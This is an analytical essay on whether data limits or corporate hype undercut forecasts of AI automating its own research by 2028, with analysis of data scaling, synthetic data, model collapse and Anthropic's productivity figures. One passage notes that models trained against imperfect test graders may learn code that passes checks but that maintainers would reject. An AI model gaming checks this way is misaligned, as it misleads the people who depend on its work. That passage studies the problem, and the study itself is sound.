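Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the most widely quoted version of the data objection in December 2024. He told NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", as Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports. He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and, according to the transcript in *Pre-training Is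 Dead*, said that "we've achieved peak data".

Human text is like fossil fuel in that people produced it over many years and cannot quickly produce as much again. But training does not use text up, so every new model can train on the same web pages. Even at peak data, a company keeps everything it has already collected and loses only the improvement that came from collecting more.

Sutskever also expected AI progress to continue, with agents, synthetic data and AI that could genuinely reason coming next. His talk therefore supports the claim that companies would have to change their methods, which they have since done, more than it supports doubts about recursive self-improvement.

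Pretraining runs did stop growing for a while around the time of the talk, which seemed to support his claim. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives other reasons for the pause, namely that companies had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance and were short of chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them. A report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study still concluded in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026).

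### Training on the same text again

The cheapest way to stretch a fixed stock is to repeat it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) adapted the Chinchilla equation by replacing the number of tokens with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R\* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, almost as much as a single pass over four times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.5 times as much as one, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times as much. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) stresses the importance of this ceiling.

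Later experiments suggest that the equation overstates the value of heavy repetition. It implies that another pass never does harm, but a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on the same text up to 16 times. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. At ordinary ratios of text to parameters, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average by four or five passes. Heavily overtrained models reached that point at about ten passes.

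Chai and Xiong also worked out that a company with more compute but no more text should enlarge the model and repeat the text more often, up to a point. With half a billion unique tokens, they predicted the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the text. Beyond that, more compute made the model worse, however they divided it between model size and repetition.

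That best run used about 35 times as much compute as a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. If frontier models behaved the same way, repetition could absorb a little over two years of fivefold annual growth in compute, though with smaller gains than fresh text would bring. The 2028 forecast already allows for repetition, so these two years shouldn't be added to it. Frontier models are also thousands of times larger than those in the experiment and often sparse, so they may benefit less from repetition. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that sparse models overfit to repeated data faster than dense ones, whatever the subject of the text.

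### Using the text that filters throw away

Companies normally filter web text heavily, and the forecast assumed that at least 60% of it was useless. That assumption now looks too strict for large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a raw collection of web pages with several filtered versions. With little compute, the raw collection gave the worst results. As compute increased, it overtook the filtered versions one after another until it gave the best results, and it overtook them sooner with larger models.

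One explanation is that a small model has no capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large one can absorb it and still learn from the useful parts. Another is that strict filtering leaves so little text that the company has to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared the top 1% of documents by quality with the next 9%. The top 1% gave better results at first, but by 30 billion tokens the model had seen those documents too often, and its loss was 2.80, against 2.33 for the broader set.

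If all the text were usable instead of 10–40% of it, the stock would be two and a half to ten times as large. At the present rate of growth in demand, that would postpone the shortage by one to three years. The gain is probably smaller, because even a large model learns less from a page of spam than from a page of a textbook, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* suggests that moderate filtering with some repetition is likely to work better than either extreme.

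### Images, video and private data

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the text of the indexed web would make the supply of data about four times as large, but at the current growth in demand, that increase would last less than two years. They concluded that images and video are not plentiful enough to prevent a shortage. It is also unclear how much a model learns about programming or experiment design from home videos, although some studies have found that training on text and other media together helps with both.

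Private text is more plentiful. The same authors estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. No company could do so in practice, because rival firms own the data, much of it is low quality, and training on people's private messages would seriously violate their privacy. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* nonetheless rejects the idea of a data wall, and points out that AI increasingly draws on private data in the context where people use it.

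Companies can also pay for data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing all day could write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They dismissed this as too expensive for general text, and companies buy small amounts of expert work instead. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the data supplier Snorkel AI tripled its valuation to more than $3.5 billion within a year while its revenue grew 18-fold. In one project, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying cancer patients' records and checked the results against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting system was right 93% of the time.

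Purchases like these add almost nothing to a stock of hundreds of trillions of tokens. But they can fill a gap in a particular skill, and AI companies already employ experts in the skills that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

Chinese is a small test case for how much a data shortage matters. It accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). That is less than 7 trillion tokens, based on the estimated 510 trillion in the indexed web. Qwen 3, a Chinese model, trained on five times as much, so its makers must have relied largely on other languages and sources. The Chinese government still considers the shortage serious enough to plan national AI datasets by 2028.

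### Pretraining when compute is plentiful and text is not

Until recently, researchers had little reason to use data sparingly, because compute was scarcer. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text, in their case only 200 million tokens. With the standard method, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the models worse.

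They first strengthened weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then always did better, and the loss approached a limit of 3.43 as the model grew. They also trained several models separately and averaged the predictions. This lowered the limit to 3.27 with models of just 300 million parameters, perhaps because each model learns different patterns in the text.

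They estimated that the combined method, with larger models as well, would match the best the standard method could do with 5.17 times as much data. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but they trained one small model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens beat the usual method on 73 billion.

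A fivefold saving in data would cover about two years of growth in demand. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving persists with more text, but a frontier company has about a million times as much text as they used, and nobody has published a test near that scale. Their result is better evidence that the standard method wastes data than that a frontier company could cut its data needs fivefold.

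### What a shortage would slow down

Running out of text would slow pretraining gradually. Nesov estimates that a 2028 model with unlimited data would have about 30 times the effective compute of a 2026 model, after counting the benefits of sparsity. With the shortage, he guesses 20 times. Gains usually follow the logarithm of compute, so the shortage would remove about an eighth of the gain. It would worsen later, and by 2031 the largest models would ideally use 15 times as much data as exists. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%. Villalobos and colleagues themselves thought that companies would probably overcome the shortage.

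The data objection could matter more if better data has been the main source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from those years. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer methods only 3.7 times. Progress from data could stop once the web has no more text to supply and filters can't improve much further. However, Patel and Han used very small training runs, in which data quality matters most. They also mention Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of this progress came from trying different datasets and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do well.

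A lack of new text would do much less to stop the methods behind recent progress. Nesov thinks OpenAI probably built o3 and later GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, which dates from early 2024. If so, nearly two years of improvement at OpenAI came from further training of that model, mostly reinforcement learning.

A sceptic can reply that reinforcement learning may only make a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, so a limit on pretraining would eventually limit everything built on it. Nesov raised this possibility in *Slowdown After 2028*, when the public evidence for reinforcement learning came mainly from competition mathematics and programming. Even if he is right, today's pretrained models may have considerable ability that companies have not yet drawn out. The data objection rules out automated AI research by 2028 only if companies finish drawing out that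 ability within about two years and the data they generate is a poor substitute for human text.

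## Whether AI can produce the data that self-improvement needs

The newer form of the data objection concerns the kind of data AI companies have, rather than the amount of text on the web. Its supporters argue that the companies lack real-world feedback and records of skilled work, and that AI cannot generate either by itself. For example, published papers describe thousands of successful experiments, but hardly any record how the researchers chose them over the alternatives.

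### Skills that leave no record

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, makes the fullest case for scepticism in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that AI gets good at whatever it can practise, but that for most jobs the web contains descriptions and advice instead of the work itself. He likens this to training AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because people post the code itself online. He guesses that without the internet, progress in AI coding would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work lacks this kind of data now, and that better learning algorithms can't help where there is nothing to learn from.

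Reed doubts that simulated practice could fill the gap. AI researchers working only inside a data centre would have to judge their models by their own tests, and a model can improve on a test without getting better at the job. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Some data also doesn't exist until people act, since nobody knows how customers will respond to a product before they see it. That is a good argument about running a business, but it applies less to AI research, because the result of a training run doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and a company can find it out inside the data centre.

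The essay is mostly about whether superhuman ability in other fields would quickly follow the automation of AI research. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed goes further, arguing that AI research itself depends on missing data. The work takes many skills learned through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Companies could try to record it, but Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks such delays would together lengthen the takeoff by several years.

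Chipmaking is an unusually hard example. A software intelligence explosion needs no new kinds of chip, and the people whose skills it does need work at AI companies, which can keep the code, experiments and messages those people produce. Those records show more about what researchers did than about why they did it, so they are probably more useful for teaching programming than judgement.

### Buying practice from experts

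AI companies already pay outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for data, according to Transformer. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that this data is specialised and that each skill takes hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up scoring guides. Suppliers advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, which builds reinforcement learning environments, of one engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness in a frontier model.

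At that pace, a thousand engineers could build about 50,000 environments a year, well within a budget of billions. Money helps less when few people have the skill. Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits how fast his company can build environments for frontier AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Designing the tasks takes expert "red teamers", who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warns that if companies try to go too fast, "you'll just produce slop".

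McIntyre sells environments, so he benefits if customers think good ones are scarce. Still, the shortage he describes is plausible. It should be worst for the most advanced skills, which a model needs once it has learned what ordinary engineers can teach it.

Some skills need feedback that no expert can supply. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because losing a game did no harm and it could start the next one immediately. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated attempts, but they have taken decades because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning. AI research falls between the two. A failed experiment uses computing power but doesn't endanger lives, and a company can run many experiments at once. However, some take weeks or months, and all of them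 require more resources than a simulated game of chess.

### Generate, check and keep

Companies can produce much of their own training data wherever a program can check the quality of the work. Suppose a model succeeds in one in ten attempts at hard mathematics problems. The company has it attempt each problem a hundred times. A program compares the answers with known solutions, or a proof checker examines every step, and the failed attempts are discarded. The company then trains the model on the rest, which makes it more likely to reason in the ways that worked. One attempt in five might now succeed, and the company can move on to harder problems. Reinforcement learning, which Patel calls "a kind of synthetic data generation", works in much the same way. In one common method, the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

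A model's unchecked output reflects only what the model has already learned, including its mistakes. A checker adds new information by identifying which attempts were right, and checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. But this works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, which is why companies buy expert demonstrations to get the process started.

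The checker also has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts 99% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, about 92% of the accepted solutions are right. If the checker instead accepts 20% of wrong solutions, that share falls to 35%. On harder problems, where the model is right only 1% of the time, even the better checker accepts as many wrong solutions as right ones. As problems get harder, the checker has to become more accurate to keep the data equally clean.

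Proof checkers come close to this standard, but tests for ordinary software miss a lot. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. A model trained against such graders may learn to write code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject.

In AI research, checking an idea usually means running an experiment. If each attempt needs a small training run of ten chip-hours, a thousand attempts at each of 10,000 research tasks would take 100 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on 100,000 chips. A large company could do that occasionally, but not if each attempt needed a run a hundred times larger. A shortage of data for training research skill is therefore partly a shortage of compute. Experiments also can't show whether a question was worth asking, and the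 ability to tell is much of what people mean by research judgement.

### When models learn from other models

Critics of synthetic data often cite model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose variety, starting with rare things. If one page in a thousand mentions some fact, and a model generates a thousand pages, there is a 37% chance that none mentions it. A model trained only on those pages will never encounter the fact, and neither will its successors.

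*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a language model of 125 million parameters. The researchers trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models still learned part of the task, but they made more errors and began to produce text the original model would never have written. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the real articles into each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

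In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing old training data with adding to it, since a company has no reason to throw its real data away. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. The next model trained either on the new set alone or on all the sets so far, including the original. Models trained only on the newest set got worse with each round, while those trained on all the sets stayed as good as the first or improved slightly. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because models also got worse, though more slowly, when trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories.

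They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If each round replaces the data, it adds as much error as the first round did, so after ten rounds the error from this source is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds at most 1/i² as much, and the total

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds about 1.64 times the original error.

These experiments were small, and the "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With image models, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) attributes collapse to several conditions besides repetition, including the quality of the first model and the share of real data. A company that keeps its real data can therefore probably avoid collapse. But self-improvement requires models to get better, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that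 a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can still do worse than one trained only on real data.

Besides preventing collapse, checking can make synthetic data more useful for training. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that a company can keep scaling up with synthetic data if it selects the good examples. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset gave better results than unchecked data, and sometimes better results than the full set of human-written examples. However, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a checker familiar with only part of the subject discards too much variety and can cause collapse. An AI company that judged ideas only by small, quick experiments might have a similar problem, because it would keep discarding ideas that work only at large scale.

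### Learning as efficiently as people

Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) argues against the sceptics but accepts part of their case. He agrees that companies have plenty of code but little data showing good research judgement. If skills that models learn through reinforcement learning don't carry over well to new tasks, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. He thinks this might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are about that stage, so his view of the near term is similar to Reed's.

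Davidson is more confident about what happens afterwards. People learn from far less data than AI does, so learning algorithms much better than today's must be possible, and automated researchers could look for them. Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

Some object that people start with advantages. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours draws on many years of other experience. Patel includes about sixteen years of that experience and still finds that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager. He also doubts that evolution supplied the missing knowledge, because the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, while a frontier model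 takes up terabytes.

Making current models larger wouldn't close the gap in data efficiency between them and people. In the Chinchilla equation, the error from limited model size and the error from limited data are about equal when a company splits its compute in the best way. An infinitely large model would have no error from limited size, so its error from limited data could double without making it worse overall. That error is B/D^β, where D is the amount of data and β is around 0.3, so it doubles when the data falls by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. Even an infinitely large model would therefore need about a tenth of the data to match today's models, while people need thousands of times less than today's models do.

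The human example therefore shows that a much better way of learning exists, but not that AI researchers would find it quickly. Davidson himself says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. The AI systems that would search for a better algorithm must first become good researchers through today's methods, which need a lot of data. This part of his reply therefore doesn't remove the delay he concedes.

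Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could even recognise a good learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Davidson replies that learning algorithms usually carry over to new fields, even though trained models often don't. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both. The Transformer network, developed for text, also works for images and sound. Davidson, who told the publication Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", argues that companies could quickly gather enough data for most jobs if AI could learn as efficiently as people. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience.

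He expects two slowdowns during the explosion. The first comes when AI invents a replacement for the Transformer network. Today's models work well with the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. No such material will exist for the replacement, so AI may at first be worse at using its own inventions than human ones. The second comes when AI surpasses the experts. Companies now improve their data by collecting what experts know, but after that AI will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

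Davidson thinks data bottlenecks would lengthen every step by roughly the same proportion. If successive doublings of efficiency would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, adding 50% to each makes them 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if the bottlenecks made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

The argument depends on the handicap not growing. If the 1.5-fold delay in this example grew by a third with each doubling, every doubling would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. The handicap might well grow, because advanced work is harder to check. It might also shrink, because new inventions would cause less delay once AI could learn about them from a few pages.

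### Better data or better use of data

The two sides also disagree about what has driven past progress in AI. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Qwen 3 has nearly the same design as Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, but is far more capable. Millidge credits this almost entirely to its training data, which included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares Qwen 3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The need for so much targeted training made him expect human-level AI slightly later. He admits that he is relying on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence.

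Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, seem to point the other way. They collected results for 231 language models and fitted a version of the Chinchilla equation in which each token counts for more every year:

D_eff = D × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

Here D is the number of tokens, Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year and g is the rate of improvement. They allowed parameters to become more effective in the same way, at a separate rate. They estimated that most of the gain in efficiency came from better use of data. For example, they attributed 16.8% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to using data more efficiently, 2.1% to using parameters more efficiently, and the rest to larger models and datasets. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck, since algorithms keep reducing the amount needed.

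But the equation can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. A newer model that needs half as many tokens may learn twice as much from each one, or its tokens may be twice as useful. Their result is therefore compatible with Millidge's claim. Anson Ho has since said so in an essay for Epoch AI, but he called the result weak evidence, because small changes to the method sometimes led it to attribute most of the improvement to parameters instead.

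Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new designs on both old and new data. Patel and Han ran a similar experiment and attributed most of the improvement to data. The gains from better data and better designs were largely independent, so better data helped old designs about as much as new ones. Their small-scale result supports Millidge on pretraining, but they didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which would matter most to a company that had run out of text.

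If Millidge is right, past software progress depended on a great deal of paid human expertise, which a data centre full of AI researchers couldn't simply multiply. But those AI researchers might get more out of existing data. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang et al. (2026) let models look things up in their own training data while answering questions. On a broad test of knowledge, this helped about as much as using five times the training compute, so ordinary training had evidently left much of the information unused.

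### Fast progress in skills that computers can check

Both sides allow for AI that improves very quickly at AI research and much more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. Algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration if

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) > 1

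Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount by which it improves each year, and C₁ is narrow capability. Suppose a 10% rise in A makes the yearly improvement 3% larger directly, and another 9% larger by making AI better at research. The sum is then 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, and progress accelerates. Broad capability does not appear in the condition, so AI could remain poor at negotiation or nursing without slowing the loop.

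This possibility defeats the data objection only if the narrow capabilities cover everything AI research requires. Some of the work, such as making code run faster on a chip, can be checked automatically and very reliably. But testing a new network design takes expensive experiments, and it may take years to learn whether a research programme was the right choice. Cunningham and colleagues show what happens if AI speeds up only one part. If training involves two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, then even if AI eliminated the compute needed for one, overall efficiency would only double. They call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

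How soon AI could achieve recursive self-improvement therefore depends on research judgement, where METR's results suggest that models are weak but improving. The data objection is currently a good reason to expect AI to automate engineering well before it automates the choice of what to study. But it does little to show that automating that choice will take decades, because AI companies employ the relevant experts and can observe their work every day.

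The objection is stronger when applied to the wider economy. A company whose AI excelled only at AI research would still need data from hospitals, factories and law firms before it could automate their work. Until then, it would have less to sell to pay for more chips. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Reed expects that AI companies will have to gather the data through slow and expensive deployment, perhaps one industry at a time.

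## The marketing objection, and what AI companies claim

The marketing objection is that AI companies may not be moving as fast as they claim, even before any shortage of chips or data slows them down. Most of the published figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company measured its own staff working with its own models, in a year when both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

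### What Anthropic reports

The fullest account is *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Anthropic published in June 2026. It reports that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but they were counting scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and other automatic tools produced some of the rest.

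In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere, Favaro and Clark give the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which is careless for a headline number. The difference is probably small, since output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower. They suspect that many respondents didn't think carefully about the question, and they cite METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

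The largest number comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark warn against reading this as a speed-up in real training, because the result depends on how much the original code could be improved.

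Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

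Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This makes it less likely that the judge simply favours other copies of Claude, and shows that good researchers still choose better than the models.

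In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and rated each from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

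### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI makes similar claims with less detail. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, its president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's models were writing or co-writing about as much of its code as Claude was of Anthropic's. The article also quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems."

In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement on its internal risk scale. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI compares this to giving every researcher another highly capable engineer. OpenAI also says its models helped the chipmaker AMD make a year's progress in chip design in less than five months, and Google says Gemini has cut some chip-layout work from weeks to hours.

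The claim that AI gives every researcher a second engineer is fairly modest. That help would at most double the labour available for research, and experiments would still need chips.

### What the critics say

Some critics dismissed Anthropic's report as soon as it appeared. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl accuses the big AI companies of jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology, not "a great leap", and doubts that Anthropic's call for the option of a pause is genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asks whether the report is "marketing hype and bluster".

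The business professor Ethan Mollick saw in it "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes this as an example of people noticing the marketing, although Mollick gives more weight to the sincerity. The tech analyst Michael Spencer observed in the same article that many of the recent very large seed investments had gone to start-ups working on RSI.

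Eryk Salvaggio made a longer case in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published just before Anthropic's shares began trading. He links talk of an intelligence explosion to the boom in AI, and notes that Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But most of his argument is technical. He thinks models have improved mainly on work that a program can check, and that this doesn't give them the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

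An older version of the objection treats the whole idea as a product of the investment bubble. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that annual gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose about fivefold. But gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%, and the paper's evidence ends before the faster progress of 2026.

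These critics accuse the companies of counting activity instead of progress, changing what RSI means, withholding the evidence that would settle the matter, and having a financial reason to exaggerate.

### What eight times more code implies

An engineer can merge eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research, because much of a researcher's job is choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI also writes longer programs than people do for the same task, and people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves.

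Anthropic gives an example of such extra work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years of engineering overstates what the company gained.

A simple economic model gives an idea of how much the eightfold figure could mean. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and that their output is

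Y = C^0.5 × N^0.5

where C is the amount of code they write and N is the amount of everything else they do. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, Y rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is one. Nobody knows the true value, but it makes little difference. The table shows what an eightfold increase in code would imply at three values of the elasticity, assuming that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

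| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

An eightfold increase in code implies nearly the same gain in researchers' output whether code is a good or a poor substitute for their other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work, so coding must have become 23 times as fast for the amount of code to grow eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code.

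The calculation doesn't hold if code can't replace any other work. Researchers who used to spend half their time on other work can at most double the amount of that work they do, so they could use at most twice as much code. If they produced eight times as much code, at least three-quarters of it would be surplus.

The estimate of 2.8 also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose, and half of what remains adds nothing to research, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 2.7-fold and the gain in output to 1.6-fold. If coding was also only a quarter of the job, the gain in output is about 1.3-fold. But AI also helps people read papers and analyse results. If it doubled the amount of this other work, eight times as much code would imply four times the output, which happens to match the median answer in Anthropic's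 survey.

Even then, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and can replace each other moderately well, 2.8 times the research labour makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If labour has a weight of only one-third, as OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests, the factor is 1.4. It would be between 1.6 and 2 with the survey's fourfold gain, and little more than 1.1 with the 1.3-fold gain.

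So eight times more code is compatible with research going anywhere from 10% faster to twice as fast. Anthropic's claim about its overall speed fits within this range. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. A company that cared only about impressing investors could easily have claimed a larger speedup.

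The critics are therefore right that the figure is a poor measure of how fast research is moving, but they would be wrong to conclude that nothing has sped up. Researchers would have gained almost nothing only if nearly all of the additional code were worthless or coding were a very small part of their work.

### Other measures with the same weakness

The 52-fold speed-up on training code is an even worse measure of progress. If a step takes a tenth of a project's time, making it 52 times as fast shortens the project by just under 10%. Favaro and Clark accept the general point, which engineers call Amdahl's law, that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

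Measures of AI use, such as Claude's share of merged code or coding agents' share of OpenAI's internal model output, have a similar problem. A company where AI wrote all the code could still make slow progress if it ran the wrong experiments.

Anthropic's September index is more relevant because it covers research tasks as well as code. But Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. The index also measures only who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people would have finished them quickly anyway, the company has gained little.

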